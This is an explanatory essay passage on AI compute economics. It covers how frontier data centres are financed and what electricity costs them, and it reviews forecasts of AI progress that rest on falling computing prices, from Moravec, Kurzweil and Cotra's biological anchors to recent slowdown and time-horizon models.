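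Investors had not yet stopped funding AI's growth by the summer of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, five large cloud companies were on track to invest more cash than their operations generated in the third quarter, so they would need savings or outside money to expand. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to computing equipment and data centres for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

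Other companies made those loans safer. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the equipment debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the rent on the data centres. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the lenders without it would also be repaid after the others.

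The case shows that a fast-growing company can borrow far more than it earns if its suppliers share the risk. It is weaker evidence that companies could raise the trillions that fourfold growth would soon require, because $50 billion is only about a twentieth of one year's investment. Smaller companies may already face a tighter limit. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three firms that rent out AI chips, described capital as the main bottleneck. Such firms have less money for equipment than a company like Google, so they would notice a shortage of capital first.

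### Electricity limits quantity more than price

Brooks also pointed to the carbon footprint of training, and AI's power use has risen along with the spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period, so most of the growth came from running more hardware and the rest from chips that do more work per watt. Total emissions can rise even as chips become more efficient, if the number of operations grows faster.

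Electricity is a small part of the cost of a whole data centre, as it is for a single rented chip. A typical data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant, costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run by Epoch's estimate. Epoch AI assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity and a further 14% for cooling and other overheads. The yearly electricity bill is then

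1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.6 billion.

The whole facility costs about $8.5 billion a year when the costs of the buildings and equipment are spread over their useful lives. Electricity makes up 7% of that, so if the price of electricity doubled, computation would cost only about 7% more.

Waiting for a power connection can cost a data centre's owner far more than high electricity prices. Buildings and equipment cost the owner about $7.6 billion a year, whether or not the chips are running. If a finished data centre waits six months for power, the delay therefore costs about $3.8 billion, which is more than six years of electricity would cost. Developers will therefore pay a great deal to get power sooner. Anthropic's data-centre partner, Fluidstack, worked with several developers at once, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the scarcity of sites that already have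 large power connections and permits.

By late 2026, the record power capacity of a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also reports that the record computing capacity doubled every seven months. These rates suggest that about 70% of the growth in computing capacity at the largest sites came from using more power and 30% from getting more computation out of each watt. If new power connections became much harder to get, computing capacity at these sites would grow much more slowly, even if chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate.

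## How forecasts of AI progress use falling computing costs

Decades before Sutton wrote his essay, forecasters were using the falling cost of computation to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how much computation it would need, then projected from a price trend when people could afford that much.

### Waiting for a $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998), whose graph Sutton later put on his slides, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Moravec multiplied these numbers to get 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

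The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that speed, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec doubted that anyone would dedicate one to imitating a single person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

Moravec's earlier forecasts had relied on spending. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a big enough computer in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Nobody started such a project, and by the mid-1980s he was waiting for cheap machines instead. His estimate of the computation needed also rose a hundredfold, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

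His account includes a fact that is awkward for Sutton's argument. For about 35 years, until around 1990, the computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million instructions a second. A machine that fast cost a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands by the mid-1980s, but researchers got cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The computation available to them hardly grew for much longer than a typical research project, even though its cost was falling.

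The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast required a much faster fall in price. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing speed around 2023. He had found that the doubling time of computing speed per dollar shrank from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by 2001, and he assumed it would keep shrinking. He thought Moore's law would end by 2019 but that other technologies, such as three-dimensional circuits, would take over. In his model, higher spending on computers also makes prices fall faster, because engineers learn to build better computers sooner.

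An H100 sold for roughly $30,000, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is a third of Moravec's estimate for the brain, which makes his forecast for the 2020s look quite good, but only one six-hundredth of Kurzweil's estimate. Kurzweil missed by about nine doublings because the fall in price didn't keep accelerating. His forecast of spending was better. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, he expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030, and investment in AI computing alone is already close to that.

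Cheaper hardware does not by itself produce software that can think. Kurzweil called brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and expected the software to come largely from scanning and copying the brain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the speed needed to run a human-level program, which is a poor guide to the computation needed to create one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report combines four quantities.

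**Computation required.** Cotra used biology to guess how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI lists her six guesses, or anchors, with the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network on short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Training a network with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, on long tasks | 10³³ | 10% |
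| Training a brain-sized network on medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Training a brain-sized network on long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Everything that nervous systems did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Task length matters because a model learns from feedback, which takes more data to produce for longer tasks. Cotra kept the last 10% of her probability for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

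**Price-performance.** She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a million-fold.

**Willingness to spend.** She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output.

**Better algorithms.** She assumed that researchers would halve the operations needed for a given result every two to three years.

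The result was an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her median date and moved it to 2040 in 2022.

Between 2025 and 2050, her assumptions yield ten doublings from falling prices and eight to twelve from better algorithms. Spending adds eight or nine, nearly all of them before it reaches the cap in the early 2040s. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, so the rest of the growth has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

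The later dates also depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet. At the rate Cotra assumed, the price of computing on ordinary chips would have fallen 6,000-fold by the late 2050s, which is roughly the limit for such chips. She mentioned optical, three-dimensional and quantum computing as ways to go further. Of all her estimates, she considered her price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", and she trusted them less for years after about 2040.

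### Right about chips, wrong about algorithms

Her assumption that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years has held up well so far. It almost exactly matches the rate Epoch measured for 2006 to 2021, though Epoch found a faster halving time of 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025. Over five years, computation becomes four times cheaper at her rate and nearly eight times cheaper at the faster one. In a forecast that covers many orders of magnitude, missing that one doubling moves the date by less than a year. Her spending figure was also fairly close, since Grok 4 cost about half of the $1 billion she expected.

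The large error was in algorithms. To measure it, forecasters use effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines as "a measure that combines compute with the quality of AI algorithms". If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, the same number of operations counts as twice as much effective compute. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, those would count as about 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms, more than Cotra's lowest anchor.

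*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review that draws on calculations by John Crox, reports that physical computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved roughly threefold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's long-run rates combine to only about 2.5-fold a year. The review puts her forecast for effective compute at 3.6-fold, perhaps because she expected faster growth before 2025. On either figure, algorithms account for more than half of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

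Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecast. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the number of operations needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers make quicker progress on a narrow task with a clear score. But later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the possible reductions in computation.

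If price-performance improved 49% a year, lower prices accounted for only about a sixth of the doublings in effective compute. Nostalgebraist, a blogger, had objected that Cotra's model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law continues. The objection is reasonable for dates after 2040, but it doesn't fit the years since 2020.

Efficiency matters for running models as well as training them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computation therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, likely because of faster memory and better software. This means the cost of an agent's work can fall even in a year when renting chips becomes more expensive.

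### An illustration: 1,000 times more computation

Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 1,000 times today's largest training compute. This is only an illustration, and 1,000 is not an estimate of what any particular ability requires. With steady growth, the wait in years is

ln 1,000 / (ln p + ln s),

where p is the yearly growth factor of price-performance and s is that of spending. The table uses the two rates that Epoch measured for chips, and its figure of 2.4 times a year for the growth in training costs.

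| Spending | Price-performance rises 49% a year | Price-performance doubles every 2.46 years | Prices stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 17 years | 25 years | never |
| Grows 2.4 times a year | 5.4 years | 6.0 years | 7.9 years |
| Grows 2.4 times a year, then stops after three years | 10.7 years | 15 years | never |

While spending grows this fast, the choice between the two measured price trends changes the date by about seven months, compared with seven years under a fixed budget. Forecasts therefore depend mostly on spending over short periods and on price over long ones. Prices still affect whether the spending is plausible. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, a developer who reaches the target in 5.4 years pays nearly $60 billion for the run. If prices stay flat, the run costs $500 billion.

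Hadshar did a similar test on Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In a 2022 tournament, about 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, answered questions corresponding to three of the model's inputs. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but their answers implied that prices would halve only every 4.1 years and spending would double only every 8.4 years. These inputs moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090. The slower growth in spending made the largest difference.

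The superforecasters badly underestimated short-run spending. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, less than GPT-4 had cost by March 2023. That error is a reason to doubt the date of 2090, though it doesn't settle what happens by 2050.

Some sceptics have relied on the hardware trend alone. Brian, a blogger writing after GPT-4 came out, gave human-level AI less than a 5% chance by 2043. He argued that specialised chips and hand-tuned code had delivered gains that engineers could make only once. A reader replied that this argument is weaker against forecasts of five to ten years. The table supports this reply, since growing budgets could have paid for most of the next decade's computation even if prices had stopped falling that day.

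### Forecasts with a slowdown

More recent forecasters have asked what happens when spending can't keep growing as fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) starts from the delay between planning a model and releasing it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so longer delays put more time between rounds.

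Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in computation adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the delays would push this back to about 2035. There was little sign of the slowdown by late 2026, although some of the growth in developers' spending reflected higher rents.

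Cheaper chips increase how much computation $1 trillion buys, but they don't affect when a developer reaches that target, since it is set in dollars. If price-performance rises 49% a year, a trillion dollars buys about seven times as much computation in 2035 as in 2030, so falling prices partly make up for a delay in reaching the target.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast what AI systems will be able to do. Their measure is the time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computation, so a slowdown in computation reduces both parts of effective compute. This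 leads to a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

If computation grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete at a given reliability also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their forecast, AI systems complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

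As a check on the rule, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each proportional increase in training compute lengthened the horizon by a similar proportion, as the rule requires, but the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. When they allowed for that flattening, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. They acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

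This forecast depends on cheaper chips more than its headline dates suggest. It assumes that operations per dollar will keep improving at their 2018 to 2025 rate, and this assumption matters more the less spending grows. OpenAI's computation and the time horizon had grown at almost the same rate, so if spending stopped growing, the horizon would double under the rule about as often as operations per dollar, which is every 1.7 years at Epoch's recent rate. If prices also stopped falling, the horizon would eventually stop growing.

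### When AI does the research

Forecasts in which AI systems speed up AI research depend least on chips getting cheaper. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added this feedback to Cotra's approach. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His model gave a median of 2043 for human-level AI. When Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into the model in 2025, the date moved to 2030, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

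At 10.7-fold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.9 years. Without the 49% yearly gain in price-performance, it would take 4.7 years. So if Sutton's premise failed and computation stopped getting cheaper, the delay would be less than a year. It would be even shorter if AI researchers made algorithms improve faster.

Whitfill and colleagues rule out this kind of acceleration by assumption. In their model, ideas are never the bottleneck because testing them takes computation, so a million automated researchers would achieve little without more chips. If they are right, AI research still depends on growing computation, and eventually on its price. If automated researchers can instead find better algorithms with small experiments, software could improve quickly without more chips.

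The evidence so far mostly measures how much researchers use AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that by October 2026 the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. That shows how fast they are handing work to agents, but not how much faster algorithms improve as a result. It also shows that automated research itself uses a lot of computation, which gives developers another reason to want cheaper chips.

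### From the bitter lesson to "scaling will continue"

Sutton's lesson compares methods, so it doesn't imply that growing computation will keep AI improving at its recent pace. Someone who accepts it completely could still believe any entry in the table above, including "never". To get a date, a forecaster has to add assumptions about how fast computing prices will fall, how spending will change and, usually, how fast algorithms will improve.

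The Bitter Lesson can be true, and investors can believe it, even if they increase their spending on computation gradually. Epoch AI points out that investors who believed the lesson might be expected to put everything into computation at once, and cites an economic model in which the best investment in 2025 was $25 trillion. But real investors don't know what the returns will be, so they prefer to grow in steps and stop if a step disappoints.

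The lesson also doesn't identify which method will succeed. Cotra assumed that developers could reach transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that some new approach would make such calculations irrelevant. By 2026 no new approach had done so, and scaling had mostly kept working. That record gives good reason to expect scaling today's methods to keep working for a while, which the lesson alone does not. Sutton himself expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large language models, so one can accept his lesson without expecting the models in most current forecasts to stay ahead.
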